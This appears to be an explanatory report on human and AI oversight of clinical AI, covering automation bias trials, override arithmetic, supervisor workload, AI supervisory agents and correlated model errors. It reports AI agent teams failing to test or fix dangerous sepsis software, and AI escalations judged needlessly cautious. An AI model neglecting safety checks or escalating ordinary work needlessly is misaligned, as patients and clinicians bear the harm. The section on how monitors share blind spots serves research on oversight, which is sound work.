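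Utah has clear answers on tasks and situations, at least on paper, but accountability is more awkward. A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, including those no doctor sees before they go out. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, but an injured patient can still seek a legal remedy.

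## Does a human check improve the final decision?

Utah's pilot requires a doctor's approval for prescription renewals until the AI worker has built up a good record. The plan is based on the assumption that this approval makes renewals safer. A doctor may stop a bad renewal, but she may also approve it, and she will sometimes refuse a correct one.

### Why supervisors miss errors

People look less closely at a machine that is usually right, which can lead to automation bias and complacency. A complacent doctor assumes that all is well and never looks for evidence of a mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained both by where people direct their attention. Attention is limited, and moving it away from a reliable machine is usually sensible. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*,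 call the habit partly "learned carelessness" and argue that experts are no less prone to it than amateurs.

The habit is hardest to resist when errors are rare. If the AI worker in the renewal clinic is wrong 2 percent of the time, a doctor who reviews its eighty routine renewals each day will see one or two bad ones, and she will gain nothing from looking closely at the rest. Bainbridge pointed out that supervisors also get less practice when the machine is more reliable.

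Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told the law school's website that many clinicians have no time to double-check.

Even an attentive doctor with enough time may have only the information that the AI collected, as g-AMIE's supervisors did, so she can check the AI's reasoning but not its facts. People defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

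A doctor who notices an AI tool's error may still let it stand, because overriding the tool can mean extra work and legal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

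### Experiments with wrong advice

In the classic medical experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so experience helped, but they still misrated more than half of the scans that had wrong suggestions.

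Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

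Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. The scores average all six cases, so if the flawed advice didn't affect the three cases where the AI was right, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of the doctors did.

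The trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals included that comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support made a correct decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support lowered accuracy below that of people working without AI.

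A second trial tested a way to reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families, so the doctors in effect received a second opinion from other machines. The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't establish which of them helped.

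Planted errors make a test artificial. When half the advice is wrong, a doctor may become suspicious after the first bad case, and six cases are too few for anyone to grow complacent. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using an AI's own mistakes. In its experiment, 46 doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources, and could change their answers.

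The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer. This happened mostly when the doctor thought a cited passage supported the AI. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the citations.

Other results are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial, pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the trial recorded harm from adopting an error in 12, which is 0.2 percent of all observations but 10 percent of those where the AI was wrong. Improvements with AI outnumbered losses. Training may also protect against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated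 Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found much less of it among those with more training, although the sample is too small to establish the size of the effect.

### When overrides help

These experiments mostly measure how often people follow bad advice. A supervisor can also do harm by rejecting good advice, so whether her check is worth having depends on both kinds of mistake.

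Let p be the AI's error rate. Let h be the share of its errors that the supervisor catches and corrects, and f the share of its right decisions that she replaces with wrong ones, which are false overrides. An AI error survives the check if she misses it, which happens in p(1 − h) of all cases. She introduces a new error in (1 − p)f of them. So:

final error rate = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

Without her, the error rate would be p. Her check lowers it only if the errors she removes outnumber the ones she adds:

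hp > f(1 − p)

Suppose a professional corrects half of an AI's errors and overrides 3 percent of its right decisions. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, her check reduces the error rate to 12.4 percent. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, the same check nearly doubles the error rate, to 3.9 percent, because she has fewer errors to correct and more right decisions to override. The two effects cancel out when the AI's error rate is f/(h + f), where h is the share of errors she corrects and f is the share of right decisions she overrides. In this example, that rate is about 5.7 percent.

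Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive an equivalent condition in a different way. Provided that the final decision always follows an answer on which the person and the AI agree, the person improves on the AI only if she is right more often than wrong when she overrides it. A clinic can't easily count the errors its doctors missed, but it can test this condition by having someone judge whether most of their overrides were right. The supervisors who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses would have failed this test, because their edits made the diagnoses worse more often than better.

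Campagner and colleagues also collected results from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The rates below come from their counts and those of Chanda and colleagues. An override is any final answer that differs from the AI's.

| What the clinicians judged | AI's error rate (p) | AI errors corrected (h) | False overrides (f) | Final error rate |
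|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 22.2% | 86% | 11% | 11.8% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 20.0% | 63% | 10% | 15.8% |
| Colorectal lesions | 27.1% | 42% | 5% | 19.8% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19.2% | 39% | 10% | 19.7% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 16.5% | 49% | 16% | 22.1% |
| Knee MRI scans | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 22.7% |
| Heart traces | 30.0% | 29% | 17% | 33.6% |
| Questions on skin disease | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% |

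The clinicians' final decisions were better than the AI's own in the first three rows and worse in the other five. The knee radiologists caught two thirds of the AI's errors, a larger share than the readers caught in two of the studies where the human check helped, but they also changed so many right answers to wrong ones that the final result was worse than the AI's. In the skin study, doctors did much better with the AI than without it, but they still gave 128 wrong answers, compared with 92 for the AI alone.

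In the seven studies, nearly nine in ten false overrides came from clinicians who had started with a wrong answer and kept it. A supervisor who sees the AI's draft before forming an opinion has no earlier answer to keep, so she would probably make fewer false overrides, but she might also catch fewer errors.

These AI systems were wrong far more often than a clinic would accept for unsupervised work, and five of the seven were simulations. With a better AI, the same checking could make decisions worse. The clinicians who rated ulcerative colitis cut the error rate from 20 to 16 percent. If the AI had been wrong only 5 percent of the time, and they had corrected the same share of its wrong decisions and changed the same share of its right ones to wrong, they would have raised the error rate to about 12 percent.

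That calculation assumes that h and f stay the same as the AI improves, which is doubtful. Doctors who come to trust a better AI may override it less, making fewer false overrides but also catching fewer errors. The formula also treats every decision as either right or wrong.

It also treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are in medicine. With the 2 percent error rate above, the doctor corrects one decision in every hundred and wrongly overrides about three. If a false override means a needless appointment and a missed error means a dangerous dose of blood thinner, the check is still worthwhile. In general, the check reduces harm if hp times the harm of an AI error exceeds f(1 − p) times the harm of a false override. This comparison leaves out the cost of the doctor's time.

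Finally, an average error rate can hide the cases where checking is useful. Suppose the renewal clinic's AI worker drafts all hundred of a day's renewals, and is wrong in 20 percent of the twenty hard ones and 2 percent of the eighty routine ones. Without a check, 5.6 renewals a day are wrong on average. If the doctor checks all hundred, with the same h and f as before, the figure is still 5.6, because on balance she adds about as many errors to the routine cases as she removes from the hard ones. If she checks only the hard ones, it falls to 4.1. This supports sorting cases by type, provided the clinic can tell which ones are hard.

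### Do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI in many fields, provides the largest body of evidence. AI agents search for new studies and extract the results, which the team uses to update its estimates. By October 2026, the meta-analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain.

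Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone. In those, the person and AI together fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone. The team's 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older AI, had found a shortfall of 0.23. A hospital that compares its doctors' performance before and after they get an AI would therefore probably see an improvement, but could easily miss that the AI would have done better alone.

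Results for individual tasks vary widely around the average. The comparison is also demanding, because choosing the better performer after seeing the results favours whichever was lucky. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review. They found better joint results when the person and the AI did different parts of the work, but they caution that this is a correlation.

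Reviews of medical studies agree that pairing a clinician with AI does not guarantee a better decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that clinicians and AI together rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to give their own answer first. This fits the many false overrides by people who kept a wrong first answer.

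A person checking an AI's answers tends to improve on the AI's accuracy when the person was the more accurate of the two to begin with. Campagner and colleagues examined seven studies. In the three where clinicians improved on the AI, they had been slightly more accurate than it before seeing its answer. In the other four, the AI had been more accurate. The researchers describe a "dominance trap", in which a person working with a much more accurate AI fails to spot the cases it gets wrong.

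*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception, in which people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. By themselves, people answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly. Working with the AI, they improved even on questions that it could not solve, so they weren't simply copying it. But they worked through the questions with the AI, whereas a supervisor who approves drafts judges work that is already finished.

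Feedback may also affect how much a human check helps. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis and found that most of them left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. There was tentative evidence that joint performance was better in the studies that did tell them. The renewal doctor rarely gets such feedback. If she refuses a renewal, she may never find out that it would have been safe.

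### Should individual clinicians do the checking?

Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that regulators and hospitals leave too much of the checking of medical AI to the clinician in the room. One of his examples, described in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, is an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the hospital's surroundings instead of the patients' symptoms. A doctor reading one X-ray at a time would have trouble noticing this, but someone comparing results across hospitals could see it.

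For now, Price would give clinicians a narrower and clearer task. He thinks institutions should state whether they want clinicians to check that an AI's output is accurate or to explain it kindly to the patient, and should train them for that task. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test AI systems with minimal help from clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. He is also concerned about access to care, because a tool that replaces a scarce eye specialist loses its value if a specialist has to confirm every result.

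In the August 2026 *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, the technology investor Vinod Khosla and others argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. They think keeping people involved to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse.

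Medical associations disagree. The essay quotes the American College of Physicians as saying that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), says "physicians have to be in the loop" and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes the case more carefully, holding doctors responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

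The experiments support Price's account of the problem. Trained doctors with time to think followed bad advice often enough to become less accurate, and a clinician with a hundred drafts to review is unlikely to do better. There is less evidence for his proposed solution. Retinal screening shows that regulators can judge an AI system without a doctor's help, at least for a narrow task. But random audits are poor at finding rare errors, and Price acknowledges that many smaller hospitals lack the staff to test AI locally.

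The *JAMA* essay depends heavily on the finding that a strong AI does better alone. According to Medical Economics, the essay cites the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. At least 20 of those were in medicine, and much of the evidence comes from other fields. Sumant Ranji, a doctor who replied in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, draws on decades of work on healthcare quality to caution that doing well on measures of process doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients. Most of the experiments on doctors described here used written cases or recorded images, and none followed patients to see whether they recovered.

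Written cases also remove a doctor's main advantage as a supervisor, which is that in a real clinic she may know something the AI doesn't. When both read the same text, she can contribute only her reasoning, which may be weaker than the AI's. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard illustration of this advantage in the 1950s. A formula may predict correctly that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Janhonen and colleagues give a medical equivalent, in which an algorithm clears a patient to go home for physiotherapy. He can't walk even on level ground, and the fact that his flat is up several flights of stairs isn't in his record.

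The Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids and the Cedars-Sinai doctors who learned something new during a visit both had this advantage. But people also see exceptions like Meehl's broken leg where there are none. Campagner and colleagues' condition requires a supervisor to recognise real exceptions more often than she invents them.

On this reading, the AMA has a good argument for keeping doctors in contact with patients, but a much weaker one for having them sign every output. In its framework, the AMA says doctors should help determine "where human oversight remains essential", not that they should sign everything. That position is close to Price's request for narrower tasks.

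They still disagree about what happens when nobody meets the patient. A doctor who renews a prescription in person may learn by accident that the patient has been fainting or can no longer afford the tablets. An AI worker can ask about both, but only if someone included those questions or it comes up with them itself. A doctor who audits the renewal afterwards will read only the answers.

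## How does a supervisor step in, and how many AI workers can one person watch?

A doctor who spots a bad decision by the AI worker in the renewal clinic still has to stop it. She can refuse the renewal with a click if it is only a draft, but if the pharmacy has already dispensed the tablets, she has to find the patient.

### Forms of override

"Override" covers several acts that require different things of the supervisor. In any of them, the supervisor can replace a right decision with a wrong one.

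| Override | Example from the clinic | What the doctor needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a proposal | She rejects a drafted renewal | Notice, and enough time to judge the case before the order goes out |
| Changing a target | She requires a kidney test within six months instead of a year | Authority over the operating limits |
| Pausing | She holds all renewals of one drug while she looks into a complaint | A control that works at once, and a safe state to pause in |
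| Taking over | She deals with one patient's request herself | Time to understand the case, and the skill to handle it |
| Reversing | She cancels a renewal that the pharmacy has received | Prompt notice, and a decision that she can still undo |
| Withdrawing the system from use | The clinic switches the AI worker off until further notice | Authority to stop the service, and staff to do its work |

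A supervisor has to refuse an action in time to stop it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) had each participant supervise four simulated military drones. At the highest level of automation, the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, so a strike went ahead if the operator was too busy with another drone to respond. A clinic can choose the opposite default and hold every order until a doctor responds. This delay is safe for most prescription renewals, at least for a day or two, but not for a patient whose blood pressure depends on a drip.

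Pausing raises the same problem. An insulin pump that loses its sensor signal falls back to the patient's programmed rates, but the faulty pumps that stopped delivering insulin altogether had no working fallback.

Supervisors may lack the authority to stop an AI worker even when the stop button works. The Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids had to defy the charge nurse, and a doctor who can refuse any single renewal may have no power to suspend the service. The clinic should decide in advance who can suspend it.

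Decisions get harder to reverse with time. Cancelling a renewal doesn't undo the effect of tablets the patient has already taken. The clinic could keep more decisions reversible by holding each of the AI worker's orders for a few hours before releasing it to the pharmacy, though this would slow the process.

### A handover, step by step

Taking over is the hardest of these acts, because the supervisor must understand a situation that developed without her. Suppose an AI worker manages fluids on several surgical wards at night. It reads each patient's heart rate and blood pressure and adjusts the drip within limits the supervising doctor has set. A man who had bowel surgery that afternoon starts to bleed internally.

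1. **01:00.** His blood pressure dips. The AI worker speeds up the drip and the pressure recovers. This is within the limits, so nobody hears about it.
2. **01:40.** The drip has reached its maximum rate, and his heart rate has climbed from 80 to 115. The AI worker alerts the doctor.
3. **01:50.** She finishes with another patient and reads the alert.
4. **01:53.** She works out what is happening. The blood pressure on the screen looks almost normal, and only the heart rate and the amount of fluid suggest that he is bleeding.
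5. **01:54.** She switches the drip to manual control and tells the nurse that she has done so. Otherwise the AI worker might undo her changes.
6. **02:00.** At the bedside she examines him, orders blood and calls the surgeon.
7. **After the operation.** A doctor decides whether the AI worker may resume. She resets its limits first, because the old ones assumed a patient who wasn't bleeding.

An hour passed between the first dip and the call to the surgeon. For the first forty minutes, nobody knew that the man needed the doctor, and her part took only ten minutes.

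Cummings and Mitchell found a similar pattern. Their drones waited 82 seconds on average while an operator worked on a problem, and 35 seconds while the operator finished with another drone. When the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention, the average wait was 264 seconds. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Only 12 people took part, so the exact figures aren't reliable. Still, the ward doctor would probably gain more from an earlier alert than from working faster. The AI worker could alert her when a patient needs more and more fluid to maintain the same blood pressure. If the alert opened with that trend, she would also spend less time working out what was wrong.

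### The limit on span

Suppose an AI worker runs for 27 minutes between requests, and each request takes the supervisor 3 minutes. In every 30-minute cycle it uses a tenth of her time, so she could serve at most ten AI workers:

(27 + 3) / 3 = 10

The formula comes from research on people who operate several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", how long it can work without attention. "Fan-out" is the number of robots one person can operate. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the related idea of neglect tolerance to study how an operator could use the time one robot leaves free to manage others.

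Olsen and Wood tested the idea on simulated robots in *Fan-out* and found that neglect time was easy to overestimate. They had measured how long a robot could run before it got stuck, but operators stepped in sooner, because they saw it heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to cope. Each time, the operator has to choose which robot to attend to, recall what it was doing, solve its problem and give it a command. The first two steps should take longer as the number of robots grows. If the same effect raised the supervisor's 3 minutes to 4.5, her limit would fall from ten AI workers to seven.

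The formula also assumes that requests arrive in perfect rotation. If they arrive at random, some will come while she is busy, and a queue forms. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait depends on her load, meaning the share of her time that requests take up:

average wait = time per request × load / (1 − load)

With 3 minutes per request, this gives:

| AI workers | Load | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
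|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 7 | 70% | 7 minutes | 26% |
| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes | 41% |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes | 64% |

Adding a ninth AI worker more than doubles the average wait. The model predicts that with ten, the queue would grow without limit.

The model assumes that new requests keep coming however long the queue is, as they would if each AI worker looked after many patients. With nine AI workers, the average wait would be only about 5 minutes if each one instead sat idle until its request was answered. The supervisor can also take urgent requests first, if the AI workers label them correctly.

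Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the fan-out formula:

number of AI workers = running time / (time per request + waiting time) + 1

If each request waits 6 minutes for attention, the supervisor's limit falls from ten to four (27/9 + 1). In their experiment, including the waits cut the estimated number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the kind of automation. The smallest cut was for the version that fired unless vetoed, which left the operator the least to do. When the computer pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones in trouble.

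Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. For the supervisor here, being busy 70 percent of the time means watching seven AI workers, or handling 14 requests an hour. The number of requests is a better measure than the number of AI workers, because one AI worker might handle prescriptions for a single ward or for a whole city.

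Medicine offers some evidence from human teams on how many workers one person can supervise. Anaesthetists often cover several operations at once, with other staff in each room. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* analysed 578,815 patients and adjusted for differences in risk. Death or serious complications affected 5.06 percent of patients when the anaesthetist covered between one and two overlapping operations, 5.25 percent at two to three, and 5.75 percent at three to four. The study can't prove that the overlap caused the harm. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is about seven patients in every thousand, which a single hospital would struggle to notice.

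Software developers who run several coding agents at once face the same limit. In the studies behind *ParallelPilot (2026)*, an interface for such work, six participants compared the job to managing people. Nobody yet knows whether management training would make developers better at it.

### Escalation and deliberate friction

A supervisor can watch more AI workers if they send her fewer requests. In Doctronic's early results, doctors judged 31 percent of the AI's escalations overly cautious. If the same share of requests were needless for a supervisor with a 90 percent load, removing them would reduce her load to 62 percent and the average wait from 27 minutes to about 5. But any rule that removes needless requests would also remove some necessary ones, and she can't correct cases she doesn't see.

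Many systems escalate to a human when the AI is unsure. This misses cases where the AI is confident but wrong, so escalation should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system in which each AI agent rates both its own confidence and the risk of the case. Requests for human help often came from agents that were highly confident but had judged the case high-risk or critical.

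Other designs deliberately take up more of the supervisor's attention. In their proposal for an "AI resident", Zhuang, Zhai and colleagues recommend "cognitive friction at high-risk transitions", the points where a mistake would do serious harm. A clinic might make the doctor type the dose of a blood thinner instead of clicking to approve it, or enter her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. This is meant to make her think about the case instead of signing automatically. The proposal is an opinion piece and includes no test of this.

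If friction raised the time per request from 3 minutes to 5 in every case, the supervisor's limit would fall from ten AI workers to about six. Doctors would probably also learn to type the dose without thinking. Both are reasons to reserve friction for a few dangerous decisions.

### Can another AI do the watching?

An AI reviewer could check every decision and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Kim and colleagues arranged AI agents like hospital staff, in tiers of nurses, doctors and specialists. Any agent can ask to send a case up a tier, and the tier above can accept it or send it back. The system outperformed other arrangements on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks.

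Removing the lowest tier hurt performance the most. Putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them everywhere, presumably because a case that the lowest tier wrongly clears never reaches the others. In a separate test, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy at medical triage from 40 to 60 percent, so people could correct many errors that the AI reviewers had left. The benchmarks use written questions and test prompts, so they don't show how the system would perform with patients.

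The most ambitious plan for an AI reviewer is ADVOCATE, a programme from ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) asked for two systems. One is an AI worker that would treat people with heart failure or a past heart attack and could change their prescriptions by itself. The other is a supervisory agent that would watch the AI worker continuously, let safe actions proceed and send risky ones to a clinician. If the AI worker's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisory agent would stop it and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H says it wants to end the practice of having clinicians approve each output.

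By the end of the second year, the AI worker should make serious errors less than 3 percent of the time, and the supervisory agent should judge its accuracy correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Suppose both just meet these targets, and the supervisory agent is equally good at recognising right and wrong actions. Of 1,000 actions, 30 would be seriously wrong. The supervisory agent would stop 28 or 29 of these, but it would also stop about 48 of the 970 right ones. Clinicians would therefore receive about 77 cases, most of them false alarms, and one or two serious errors would get through. At 3 minutes per case, the reviews would take nearly four hours, far less than checking all 1,000 actions.

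ARPA-H has since chosen Stanford University to build the supervisory agent. The agent will filter out unusual cases, apply fixed rules, and then use a more powerful AI to research the remaining claims and give reasons for each verdict. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme independently. Health systems will later compare the AI worker with usual care in randomised studies, which should provide much better evidence than benchmarks.

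### Shared errors

Suppose an AI worker and its AI reviewer each get 10 percent of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 percent of cases. If they get the same cases wrong, the reviewer catches none of the worker's errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* argues that two models from one family make nearly the same errors, because they share training data and design.

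Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)*, the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *When Does a Second Model Help? (2026)* cites an analysis of one leaderboard in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models (2026)* tested 15 models from five families and found that mixing families made errors less correlated but did not remove the blind spot. Agreement between two models doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong.

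ARPA-H requires teams to develop and train the supervisory agent separately, partly to stop it from simply agreeing with the AI worker. But the programme excludes teams that want to build a foundation model from scratch, so both agents could be built on similar models and miss the same errors. A reviewer is more independent if it can check the AI worker's output against another source, such as a fixed rule, a new blood test or a pharmacy record.

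Some AI reviewers also miss errors because nobody has told them to look. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review? (2026)*, two models reviewed research papers containing 145 planted errors and found only a small fraction of them. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

### When every agent leaves safety to another

Teams of AI agents can also fail because each agent keeps to its own task. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked AI agents to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

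With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A hospital therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's record on a different task.

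Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they found fewer dangerous results. They were also less likely to fix the ones they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The explanation fit the news task less well.

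Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any part of the system, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The experiment covered only Claude models and used the single agent's choice between cost and safety as the standard. Still, it suggests that a hospital shouldn't expect more reviewers to make a system safer unless one of them is responsible for the result as a whole. The same may be true when a doctor and an AI reviewer each assume that the other is checking.

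### Should any result be final?

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that no AI diagnosis should be "final and unreviewable", however accurate the system is. Accountability usually follows whoever makes the decision, so if no person reviews a result, a patient who gets a wrong one has no one to hold accountable. They want every system to give patients and clinicians a way to request a human review before anyone acts on the result. Hospitals should check that a system has this feature before they buy it, whether or not the law requires it.

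One example is software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays in Tanzania. Its makers designed it to work without trained readers or an internet connection, because radiologists are scarce. Patients have no formal way to ask for a person to check the result. If the software misses the disease, they may go home untreated and infect others.

Where clinicians are scarce, giving patients a right to a clinician's review takes time from other patients. But reviewing on request takes much less time than reviewing everything. If a clinic takes 200 X-rays a day and a radiologist needs 3 minutes for each, reading them all would take ten hours. If 5 percent of patients asked for a review, those reviews would take half an hour. The images still have to reach a radiologist, though, which could take days from a clinic with no internet connection.

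Brown and Yamoah describe their principles as hypotheses and haven't tested whether such clinics could follow them. Delaying care for every requested review could do harm. If the software flags a patient, the clinic should go ahead with the follow-up test, which will check the result. A review is more useful for a patient who keeps coughing after the software clears them, because otherwise nobody may look for the disease again.

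## Do explanations help a supervisor catch mistakes?

When the night doctor opened the alert about her bleeding patient, she needed three minutes to work out what was wrong. A better explanation on the screen might have saved some of that time, or it might have misled her. It could have covered at least four different things:

| What the screen explains | What it might show about this patient |
|---|---|
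| What the system is doing now | The drip has run at its maximum rate since 01:40, and he has had 1.2 litres since 01:00 |
| How sure it is | It is 85 percent confident that he needs more fluid |
| Which evidence it used | Heart rate and blood pressure, with no blood count since the operation |
| Why it chose this action | Patients often lose fluid after bowel surgery, and his pressure rose when the drip sped up |

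The amount of fluid suggests bleeding, and the missing blood count gives her something to check. The reason for the action is sensible in general but wrong for this man, and a doctor in a hurry might accept it.

She would get all four while she can still change the drip. An account written afterwards serves other purposes, such as telling the family what happened.

### Advice with and without reasons

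Researchers usually test explanations by giving some clinicians only an AI's answer and others the same answer with reasons. Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether the reasons help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI is mostly right, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people more likely to accept every answer, right or wrong.

A 2023 study in *JAMA* exposed this problem. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), it recruited clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had to decide why patients were struggling to breathe. All of them saw the AI's ratings for three possible causes, and half also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray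 that the AI had relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also showed them deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not reverse this drop, even when they plainly highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

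Unlike a heatmap, which only shows the parts of an image a model relied on, a language model can write out an argument for its diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

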